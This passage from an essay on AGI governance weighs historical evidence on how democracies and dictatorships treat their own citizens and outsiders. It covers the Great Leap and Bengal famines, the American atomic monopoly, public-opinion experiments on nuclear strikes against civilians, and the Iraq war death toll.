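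Estimates of the Chinese death toll run from 16.5 million to 45 million. The demographer Ansley Coale produced the low figure in 1981, and Judith Banister estimated 30 million in 1987. The high figure comes from Dikötter's work in Chinese archives. Econlib (2011) quotes him as counting at least 45 million excess deaths between 1958 and 1962, including at least 2.5 million people whom officials and militias beat or tortured to death. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* gives 36 million. The estimates differ because researchers disagree about how many deaths went unrecorded, what the normal death rate was, and which years to include. The government also minimised the figures at the time.

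The Chinese government learned from the disaster. It cut the share of the harvest it took from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and China has had no famine since. It also cared what peasants thought, since they were its main supporters, and it ran propaganda campaigns that blamed the famine on bad weather and corrupt officials. So an authoritarian government can correct its mistakes and may feel some pressure from the public. But China's correction came after tens of millions of deaths, and Mao remained in power until he died in 1976.

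### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people. It had its own elected ministers, but Winston Churchill's coalition government in London controlled the shipping Bengal needed for imports. That government answered to an elected Parliament, but Bengalis had no vote in British elections, and Parliament had postponed the next general election because of the war.

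The best account of this government's decisions is the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942, which ended Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. To deny supplies to any Japanese invaders, officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. This deprived many fishermen and boatmen of their livelihoods. In October a cyclone hit the coast, and a fungus damaged the rice crop. By December the government in Delhi was warning London of a crisis. Yet in January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's first minister that he must send more rice to Ceylon even if Bengal went short.

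For months, officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta insisted that there was enough food and hoarders were keeping it off the market. They searched the villages in June and Calcutta in August, and found almost no surplus rice. Rice prices in Calcutta had doubled between November 1942 and the following spring, and by late 1943 prices in parts of eastern Bengal were about eight times the November 1942 level. The rest of India was supposed to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year but sent only 44,000 in the first seven months, partly because neighbouring provinces had restricted exports to protect their own supplies.

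By July Linlithgow had changed his mind and was asking urgently for imports. Leo Amery, the minister for India, took the request to the war cabinet on 31 July. The cabinet blamed hoarding and offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would be held in Ceylon until further instructions. A leading merchant and politician in Bengal put the shortage at about a million tons. On 24 September the war cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. When Amery made a last plea on 10 November, Churchill's first response was to complain about "Indians breeding like rabbits".

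In *Demographic crisis* (History Ireland, 2010), Ó Gráda puts the deaths in Bengal at over two million. Sen and the World Peace Foundation say about three million. Births and deaths there were poorly registered, so a precise count is impossible.

Researchers disagree about how far policy was to blame. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that Bengal had enough food in 1943 but that wartime speculation and panic made it too expensive for the poor. The economist Peter Bowbrick disputes Sen's estimate that there was at least 9% more food per person than in 1941. He argues that stocks from the previous year were very low and that famine was inevitable without large imports. Ó Gráda also believes there was a real shortage, because the searches found so little and so many starving families sold their land. He thinks Britain could easily have made up the shortage in peacetime, and he blames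 the famine mainly on its unwillingness to divert food from the war effort.

Ships really were scarce. The minister for war transport said he did not have enough even for the military operations already planned. But General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in India, told London that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. Amery wrote in his diary that, from the point of view of the war, Churchill might be right to care less about starving Bengalis than about starving Greeks. The shortage forced London to choose how to use its ships, but it doesn't fully explain London's decision.

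Neither of Sen's mechanisms worked properly for Bengal. According to the *Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, wartime censorship largely kept the famine from the British public until late September. The *Statesman* had repeated the official line for months before it published photographs of the victims in August. In *The Idea of Justice*, quoted in ThePrint, Sen argues that public criticism and parliamentary pressure would not have let officials think as they did. But Churchill made his remark about rabbits weeks after the news had reached Britain, which suggests that publicity does less for people who have no vote.

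There is also little sign that British voters punished anyone for the famine. Churchill lost the 1945 election, but the winner was Clement Attlee, who had been his deputy throughout the famine. Newsinger, in *The Famished Raj*, complains that biographies of Attlee and histories of the war cabinet do not mention the famine.

### India after independence

India has not had a famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Sen treats this as strong evidence for his claim, because famines continued until the end of British rule and then stopped suddenly. But peace, independence and democracy all came to India within a few years of each other, and any of them might have helped. China has also avoided famine since 1961 without becoming a democracy. Comparing states within India gives better evidence. Ó Gráda cites research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that state governments gave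 more disaster relief where more people read newspapers and politicians were more accountable to voters.

Critics, including Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, often point to the drought in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967. Official death rates imply about 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second, although some demographers think the records are too poor to show whether there was a famine. According to Plümper and Neumayer (2007) in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, the central government at first denied that the crisis was severe and refused to help, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. The state government lost the election, and its successor made the declaration. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it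 had requested, and most of it came from the United States.

The election therefore delayed the response and then brought in a government willing to admit the problem. Plümper and Neumayer attribute such delays to the cost of relief, which people who are not hungry pay through taxes or higher food prices. A government that wants to stay in office weighs the anger of the people who pay against the votes of the hungry. Their explanation is close to selectorate theory and implies that a democracy is most likely to neglect a small group whose votes will not decide an election.

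Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had famines under elected governments. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, suggests in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) that Malawi's government may have had almost no room to act, and that Niger's victims may have mattered little politically. Both famines killed fewer than 100,000 people. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* defends Sen by arguing that these countries were still consolidating their democracies. This defense has some merit, but it could make Sen's claim true by definition if its defenders treat every famine as proof that a democracy was not functioning.

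Statistical studies avoid this problem because researchers decide in advance what counts as a democracy. Plümper and Neumayer found 35 deadly famines in 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. The nine in democracies killed an average of about 43,000 people each, compared with about 82,000 for the 26 in autocracies. Slightly under a third of the countries were democracies, so democracies had only a little less than their proportionate share of deadly famines. The average death tolls depend heavily on a few disasters, such as Sudan's 1988 famine, which killed an estimated 250,000 people under an elected government. After allowing for income, civil war, food aid and other factors, each one-point improvement on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with slightly less than half as many expected deaths.

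Another essay from the World Peace Foundation, by Raffael Hueberli, counts 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since the end of colonial rule. Thirteen were in closed autocracies, eight in electoral autocracies and one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016). None were in liberal democracies, but Africa has had few of those, and 17 of the 22 occurred during armed conflicts. The count also appears to leave out Malawi and Niger or to class them as autocracies. Together, these studies support a weaker version of Sen's claim, in which democracy makes large famines much less likely but does not rule out famine.

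India's record on everyday hunger is much worse. In a 1989 book, Sen and Jean Drèze compared normal death rates in India and China, which were about 12 and 7 per thousand in the mid-1980s. Given India's population, the difference came to almost four million deaths a year. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths added up to more than the death toll of the Great Leap famine. The victims could vote and newspapers were free to write about them, but malnutrition kills steadily and is rarely news. An elected controller of AGI might likewise act quickly on a sudden disaster but tolerate a slow one for decades, even one that harmed its own voters.

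### Voters and outsiders

If the Great Leap famine killed 30 million people, it killed about 5% of China's population. The Bengal famine killed between 3% and 5% of Bengal's. This comparison is slightly unfair to Britain, because it sets the worst-hit part of India, a country of nearly 400 million people, against all of China, where some provinces lost far more than 5%. Still, being ruled by an elected government in London did little to protect Bengalis, who were not among the voters who could remove it.

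Mao's government created the shortage in peacetime, took food from people who were starving and used force to keep them in their villages. London's policies on boats and rice made the famine in Bengal worse, but its greatest failure was refusing to help while it fought a war. Many people would judge Mao's government more harshly, and an AGI controller that neglects outsiders is probably less dangerous than one that attacks them.

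The two famines show how a dictatorship treated its own citizens and how a democracy treated outsiders. The Bengal famine shows that a democracy can let millions of outsiders die without voters punishing its leaders, though a single case cannot show how often this happens. A fair comparison would also include how dictatorships treat outsiders, and some have treated them far worse than Britain treated Bengal. Nazi Germany, for example, planned to starve millions of Soviet citizens to feed its army. The Bengal famine therefore cannot show that outsiders would be as badly off under a democratic controller as under an authoritarian one.

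There is more evidence that democracy protects voters, including studies of many countries as well as India's history. That protection is weaker for citizens with little political influence. De Waal finds that very few famines strike countries with above-average freedom of expression, and almost all of those few involve either a state too weak to act or a targeted minority. His examples include southern Sudan, north-eastern Nigeria and Israel's targeting of Gaza, whose residents have no vote in Israeli elections.

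If the American government controlled AGI, about 96% of the world's people would be outsiders to that government. Unlike Bengalis in 1943, most of them have a government of their own that can buy food abroad, make alliances and threaten retaliation. How much that would protect them depends on whether the controller had a decisive advantage.

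## The American atomic monopoly and public approval of killing civilians

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. No other episode comes closer to a democracy controlling AGI alone. An elected government had a weapon far more destructive than any of its rivals' weapons, and many of its own scientists warned that the lead would last only a few years. The people most affected by its decisions, in Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union, could not vote in American elections.

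### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Wellerstein (2020) concludes in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* that probably nobody will ever know how many people died. Most writers use one of two sets of estimates. The low estimates, from investigations in the 1940s, are about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. The high estimates, from later research, are about 140,000 and 70,000. The total is therefore between 110,000 and 210,000, and most of the dead were civilians.

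The atomic bombings continued an existing government policy of bombing cities. In March 1945 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo in one night, killing perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino writes in *Moral Character or Character of War?* (2016) that there was virtually no public opposition to the bombing of German civilians either.

Voters had no chance to object to the atomic bomb beforehand because they did not know it existed. The project to build it cost about $2 billion, but only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A free press and an elected legislature can't restrain a programme they have never heard of, and they couldn't restrain a secret AGI project either.

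When Americans did find out, they approved. A Gallup poll taken within days of the bombings found 85% in favour and 10% against. Another polling company, Roper, offered a wider choice of answers that autumn, and pollsters repeated its question 70 years later. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, gives both sets of results:

| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2015 |
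|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated a bomb on an unpopulated area first | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows add up to 76% in 1945 and 31% in 2015. An earlier repeat by Valentino had much the same result. This is a large drop, but the 2015 respondents were judging a war that most of them knew only from history and in which they had nothing to lose, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want in a war of their own.

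### Britain and the Baruch Plan

British scientists had helped start the bomb project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed in writing to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which was a gain for democratic control at home, but it also stopped the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain.

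Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept them secret. Churchill later said McMahon had told him there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. By then it had given up its right to be consulted before America used the weapon. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain showed it could make a hydrogen bomb alone.

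So the United States cut off a democratic ally that had contributed to the work, and shared again once the ally needed its help less. This is discouraging for any country that hopes its friendship with the United States will let it benefit from an American AGI. It also suggests that a president's promise is much less reliable than one that the legislature has seen and approved.

In the same year, the American government offered to give up its monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee thought inspections would not be enough, since a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make explosives. Under its plan, only the authority could legally run such plants, so finding one run by a national government would be a clear warning.

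Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules must be punished and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before settling the details of inspection, and that the veto stay.

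Each side asked the other to take the risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while America still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required America to disarm without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building weapons. Even if both had disarmed, America would still have known how to make a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

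Any plan would probably have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied him with a design. But the American government did little to make its offer look sincere. It kept producing bombs throughout the talks and tested two of them in the Pacific in July 1946. The offer counts in favour of a democratic controller, since few governments have proposed to hand over their most powerful weapon. It also shows that a controller can be willing to share in principle and still insist on being the last to give up its advantage.

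### Preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic lead while it lasted by starting a preventive war, an attack on a rival that is expected to become more dangerous later. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace".

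Truman's government disowned the speech, and on 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". Around the same time, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

Officials had already considered a preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, and had rejected it on moral and practical grounds. They thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They predicted that the public "would probably rally" behind the war anyway, though many would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024). They expected such doubts to be more common in other countries, especially in western Europe. They also believed that atomic bombing would not force the Soviet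 government to surrender, and that its army could still take most of Europe and Asia.

These officials expected voters to support a war that the officials themselves considered wrong and unlikely to succeed.

### Why the United States held back

The simplest explanation for American restraint is that the United States was too weak to do much more. Declassified government figures give the size of its atomic stockpile at the end of each year:

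| Year | Atomic weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

The air force could have done even less than these numbers suggest, and the monopoly did not amount to a decisive advantage. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), in 1947 none of the bombs in the stockpile was ready for use. It took 39 men more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft, all based in New Mexico, could carry them. In 1949 a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

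The other explanation is moral. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that public revulsion, protest movements and diplomacy at the United Nations helped create a powerful norm against using nuclear weapons after 1945. Leaders came to see nuclear weapons as different from other weapons and, eventually, to regard using them first as almost unthinkable. She thinks the norm was only beginning to form during the Korean War, which started in 1950.

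Truman's words partly support her. The day after Nagasaki he ordered that nobody drop a third bomb without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and was not a military weapon. But this was the conscience of one man, and almost a quarter of the public wished he had dropped many more bombs. If his conscience restrained him, Americans and Russians were as lucky to have him as president as they were to have the American system of government.

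The Korean War is a better test than the years of monopoly, because shortages of bombs mattered less each year. America had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons by the end of 1953 and never used one, though its battlefield opponents, North Korea and China, had none. In November 1950, Truman told a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. Pauly (2010) writes in *Containing the Atom* that this was not true, but it prompted the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, to fly to Washington to plead with him. Foreigners without a vote could therefore get a hearing, at least when they led an important ally.

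The United States also had practical reasons not to use the bomb in Korea. There were few suitable targets, generals wanted to save the weapons for a war in Europe, and the Soviet Union might have entered the war. Dwight Eisenhower's government seriously discussed using nuclear weapons there in 1953. The norm against using nuclear weapons, however strong it was, didn't cover other weapons. American aircraft destroyed most of North Korea's cities with ordinary explosives and napalm, killing a very large number of civilians.

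The best evidence that America had reasons other than weakness for not starting a preventive war comes from 1954. By then it had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Soviet bombers would have struggled to reach American cities. Eisenhower still called preventive war an impossibility, and his official policy rejected it. But a Soviet counterattack could have devastated western Europe, so he also had a strong selfish reason to avoid war.

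Military weakness seems enough to explain why America did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Moral discomfort and pressure from allies probably mattered more as the American arsenal grew, but their influence is hard to separate from that of growing Soviet power.

No authoritarian state has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so there is nothing to compare this case with. The United States is the only democracy or dictatorship to have used nuclear weapons in war, but it is also the only country to have had the bomb during a world war against an enemy that could not retaliate with one. It is therefore misleading to compare its record with those of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, which have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them. Stalin might have behaved much worse in the American position. He imposed communist governments on eastern Europe with an ordinary army, which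 is some reason to think he would have demanded more with a monopoly on the bomb.

The case shows that a democracy can use an overwhelming weapon on civilians, and that it doesn't necessarily use a temporary lead to conquer its rivals. How reassuring the second point is depends on why the United States held back. A controller of AGI with a decisive advantage wouldn't have to worry about having too few bombs or losing western Europe, so only conscience, allies and voters could restrain it.

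### American soldiers and Iranian civilians

Political scientists have tested what voters would want by describing an imaginary conflict to many people and varying the details at random. If two groups read stories that differ in only one detail and then answer differently, that detail probably caused the difference.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about the same number of Syrian civilians. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed. Most participants who opposed using nuclear weapons worried that other countries might later use them against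 America or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, not a taboo against using them.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then designed a version of Truman's choice for a modern audience. As Sagan and Valentino (2017) report in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, they surveyed a representative sample of Americans in 2015. Participants read that Iran had started a war in which thousands of American troops had died. The president could continue the ground invasion, which would cost another 20,000 American lives, or shock Iran into surrender by bombing a city. Different groups read about different attacks:

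- In one group, a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 56% preferred it to the invasion.
- In another, a conventional attack would kill the same number, and 67% preferred it.
- In a third, a nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. Slightly under half preferred it, but about 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan calling the 60% figure the study's most shocking finding. It measures willingness to go along with the president, which is a lower standard than wanting the attack, but that willingness matters most to a leader who has to win the next election. The first two results suggest that the word "nuclear" reduced support by about 11 points. Any reluctance to kill 100,000 civilians was much too weak to produce a majority against it. If voters object to a particular weapon, their objections may not apply to new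 weapons that AGI makes possible.

The participants had motives beyond saving American lives. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, remain as a spiritual leader, with no political power but safe from prosecution. According to Preble, 41.1% chose this deal, but 40.3% preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear bomb. Some participants explained their answers with open hatred, and one wrote "Kill the cockroaches." Preble also points out that Iran starts the war in the story, and that Americans might be less willing to kill civilians in a war their own country started.

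A larger and more recent survey found lower support. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments from autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. The experiments varied the number of American soldiers who would die if a ground war with Iran continued. When no number was given, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When 40,000 soldiers would die, exactly half did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Across the whole survey, about 70% of the choices were for continuing the ground war.

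Support for a nuclear strike in this study depended heavily on the danger to American soldiers and only slightly on the number of foreigners who would die. When 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike, and it made little difference whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million (20,000 for each soldier). The study doesn't prove that Americans have become gentler since 2015, because the sample was not nationally representative and the details of the story differed.

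This is roughly what selectorate theory would predict, since American soldiers and their families can vote in US elections and Iranians cannot. If a government with AGI used robots to do the fighting, voters would no longer need to kill foreign civilians to save their own troops, but they would also lose one of their main reasons to oppose a war.

The researchers also asked about eight attitudes that they associated with punishment, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five of these views were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as people who held none or one. Republicans supported the smaller strike more often than Democrats (43.5% against 20.6%), but the gap almost disappeared among people who were equally punitive. The exception was the least punitive group, which contained very few Republicans.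 Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, but less willing when it gave none.

Adding an option also changed people's minds. Some participants first chose between the ground war and a bomb that would kill 2 million people, and 27.6% chose the bomb. When they were then also offered a bomb that would kill 100,000, the share who wanted to use either bomb rose to 40%. One participant described the smaller bomb as "kind of like a bargain". An official who decides which options to publish could therefore increase public support for an attack without lying.

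Americans aren't unusual in these attitudes. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and target civilians, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In every country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. An AGI project run by several democracies would answer to voters whose views on these questions might differ only slightly.

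### Whether people think about the law first

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) challenged the pessimistic reading of the Iran experiment. They repeated its question about a conventional attack on an Iranian city, with variations, and found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. They argued that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

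UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, reports that people were much less likely to support the attack if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics. This held even for people who knew little about the law or disagreed with the norm. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians and prisoners in war, were also less likely to approve.

Sagan and Valentino defended their findings in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published debate with their critics. They had called Americans' commitment to protecting civilians "shallow" and suggested that researchers look for ways to restrain what they saw as disturbing instincts. Asking people to think about the law seems to be one such way, so the two sides are closer than they appear. Many people believe it's wrong to kill civilians, but they can set that belief aside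 when they read about dying soldiers and can return to it when reminded.

The main dispute is over which experiment more closely resembles a crisis. In a war, lawyers, churches and newspapers would talk about the rules, and they have more freedom to do so in a democracy. But the government would also talk about American deaths, and television would show the enemy's atrocities. Carpenter and Montgomery give good reason to think that independent institutions can make voters more humane. This makes the press and the courts more valuable to foreigners than elections, and it makes secrecy especially dangerous to them.

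Valentino notes that the United States has not deliberately attacked civilian populations on a large scale since the Vietnam War, but he attributes this only partly to moral change. He also gives a lot of weight to two other causes. American officers came to believe that killing civilians makes an enemy fight harder, and recent wars have killed too few American troops to create much demand for a decisive attack. Neither cause would protect foreigners if a war were going badly or a new technology made mass killing effective.

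### Attacks on democracies and the Chinese public

Voters may care more about some foreigners than others. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks studied why democracies rarely fight one another. They asked people in Britain and the United States whether their own armed forces should bomb the nuclear sites of a country that was building its first nuclear weapon. Half the participants read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not.

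In Britain, 34% supported attacking the non-democracy and 21% supported attacking the democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53% and 42%. The target country's alliances, trade and military strength varied independently of whether it was a democracy, so they do not explain the difference. Tomz and Weeks found that people considered a democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one.

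About half of the Americans surveyed supported bombing the country in this story if it was not a democracy, just to stop it from getting a powerful weapon, even though it had not attacked anyone. In Baliga and colleagues' model, democratic voters punish needless aggression, but Tomz and Weeks show how little it may take for a country to seem like a threat. If a democratic government said that an authoritarian rival was six months from AGI, many of its voters might well support a strike on the rival's data centres.

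In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Bell and Quek (2018) gave people in China a similar story about the spread of nuclear weapons. Like people in Western democracies, the participants were less willing to use force against a democracy than against a non-democracy. This result may not be very robust. In another experiment, Chinese participants who knew whether the United Nations had approved the use of force no longer distinguished between democracies and other countries, and UN approval had a larger effect.

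Even so, the finding counts against the view that democracy protects foreigners by giving citizens better values. If Chinese and Western citizens feel similarly about attacking foreigners, any difference in their governments' conduct must come from something else, such as the freedom to criticise a war or the power to remove the leader who started it. Bell and Quek did not ask people to choose between the lives of Chinese soldiers and foreign civilians, so their results cannot show whether the Chinese public would be more or less ruthless than the American public in a war like the one in the Iran experiment.

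Greater public influence would not necessarily make China more peaceful. The political scientists Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed people in mainland China about Taiwan, a self-governing island that the CCP claims as Chinese territory. About 55% supported a full-scale war to take the island, and about a third opposed it. A Chinese government that had to win elections might face more pressure to invade than the CCP does now. However, the CCP controls what Chinese schools teach and newspapers print about Taiwan, and some participants may have given the answer they thought was safe. Voters in a democratic China would hear other arguments and might reach different conclusions.

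## The Iraq war and the record of harm abroad

The wars that governments have fought are better evidence of how they treat outsiders than surveys about imaginary wars, because people who answer surveys risk nothing. Nathan J. Robinson, who edits Current Affairs, thinks this evidence defeats the case for a democratic lead. Amodei concedes that the people most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI are Chinese. Robinson replies that "authoritarian" describes a country's internal affairs, and that a state can repress its own people without threatening anyone else. He thinks foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. By that test he judges the United States far worse than China, citing Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments and the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

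His argument doesn't require Americans to be unusually wicked. American elections, courts and newspapers might work perfectly for Americans and still do nothing for a family in Baghdad. In that case, the institutions that make America a better place to live would give a foreigner no reason to want it to control AGI.

### False claims about weapons

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The main reason they gave publicly was that its dictator, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American intelligence agencies had told Congress this in October 2002. State Department analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. The main physical evidence for it was some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, and Energy Department experts doubted that these were for enriching uranium. Both doubts appeared in a secret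 report that few members of Congress seem to have read in full.

In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. UN inspectors carried out over 700 inspections in the months before the war and found no stocks of banned weapons. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

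The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in October 2004 that Saddam had destroyed his chemical weapons and ended his nuclear programme in 1991, though he hoped to revive his weapons programmes. Two official inquiries blamed the intelligence agencies and found no sign that politicians had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. But in 2008 a Senate committee found that President George W. Bush and his officials had suggested a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence did not support.

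Some of the most important doubts were public before the war, and most Americans supported it anyway. Gallup found 72% in favour just after it began. The House of Representatives had authorised it by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. Five months into the war, a *Washington Post* poll found that 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the 11 September attacks, though there was no good evidence that he had. Reporters at the Knight Ridder newspapers had questioned the government's claims from the start, but more influential papers often repeated them. In May 2004 the *New York Times* admitted that some of its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been.

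Other democracies judged the same evidence differently. France, Germany and Canada refused to take part, and Turkey's parliament voted down a plan to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. The war is therefore better evidence of how the American system can fail when its people are frightened than of how democracies behave in general. A claim that a rival was close to AGI would be even harder to check than a claim about chemical weapons, because the evidence would be secret software in guarded buildings.

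### How many Iraqis died

Researchers have estimated the war's death toll in two ways. Iraq Body Count, a project based in Britain, collects press reports and official records of individual deaths. This gives a reliable minimum, but it misses deaths that nobody recorded. Other researchers interviewed a sample of households about relatives who had died and scaled up the answers to the whole population. Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published the best-known of these surveys in *The Lancet* in 2006. The World Health Organization and the Iraqi government ran the much larger Iraq Family Health Survey, which appeared in 2008, and Amy Hagopian and colleagues published another in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013.

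| Source | Period | Households | Estimated deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003–2011 | – | 120,000 civilians, from violence |
| Burnham and colleagues | March 2003–July 2006 | 1,849 | 655,000 excess deaths (393,000–943,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | March 2003–June 2006 | 9,345 | 151,000 from violence (104,000–223,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003–mid-2011 | 2,000 | 405,000 excess deaths (48,000–751,000) |

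"Excess deaths" are deaths from all causes above the number expected at the pre-war death rate. They include people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed, so the estimates differ partly because they count different things. But Burnham and colleagues attributed about 600,000 of the excess deaths they estimated to violence, four times as many violent deaths as the Iraq Family Health Survey found for almost the same period.

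The families in Burnham's survey had about 12,800 members in a country of about 26 million, so each person represented roughly 2,000 Iraqis. They reported about 300 violent deaths, which scales up to about 600,000. If the interviewers happened to visit streets with more bombings than average, each extra death they recorded added about 2,000 to the total and widened the gap with the larger survey. Critics think this happened, and in 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to explain his methods fully. The larger survey also had problems. Its interviewers worked for the government, so families might not have admitted certain deaths to them, and about a tenth of the chosen areas were too dangerous to visit.

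Hagopian and colleagues attributed over 60% of the excess deaths they estimated to violence, which would be about 240,000 people. An estimate of 150,000 to 250,000 violent deaths by 2011 seems reasonable, but none of these studies can establish the number.

Most of the people who killed civilians in the Iraq war were not American. Madelyn Hicks and colleagues used Iraq Body Count's records up to March 2008 to attribute 12% of violent civilian deaths to the coalition and 11% to insurgents fighting it. Unidentified attackers killed 74%, many of them in murders between Sunni and Shia Muslims. The coalition had removed the government and disbanded its army but could not keep order. It had also removed Saddam Hussein, who killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988 by Human Rights Watch's estimate, so some Iraqis were safer. A government with AGI might do similar harm to foreigners through a confident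 plan that went wrong, without wanting any of them to die.

### What accountability achieved, and when

American institutions eventually exposed the war's false premises and the worst abuses, and voters punished the party responsible. The following table lists the main events alongside the number of civilian deaths Iraq Body Count had documented by the end of each year.

| Year | Events | Civilian deaths so far |
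|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Journalists reveal torture at Abu Ghraib prison; investigators report no weapons stockpiles; Bush wins re-election | 24,000 |
| 2006 | Bush's party loses both chambers of Congress, and his defence secretary resigns | 70,000 |
| 2008 | Bush agrees to withdraw by the end of 2011; voters elect Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion | 106,000 |
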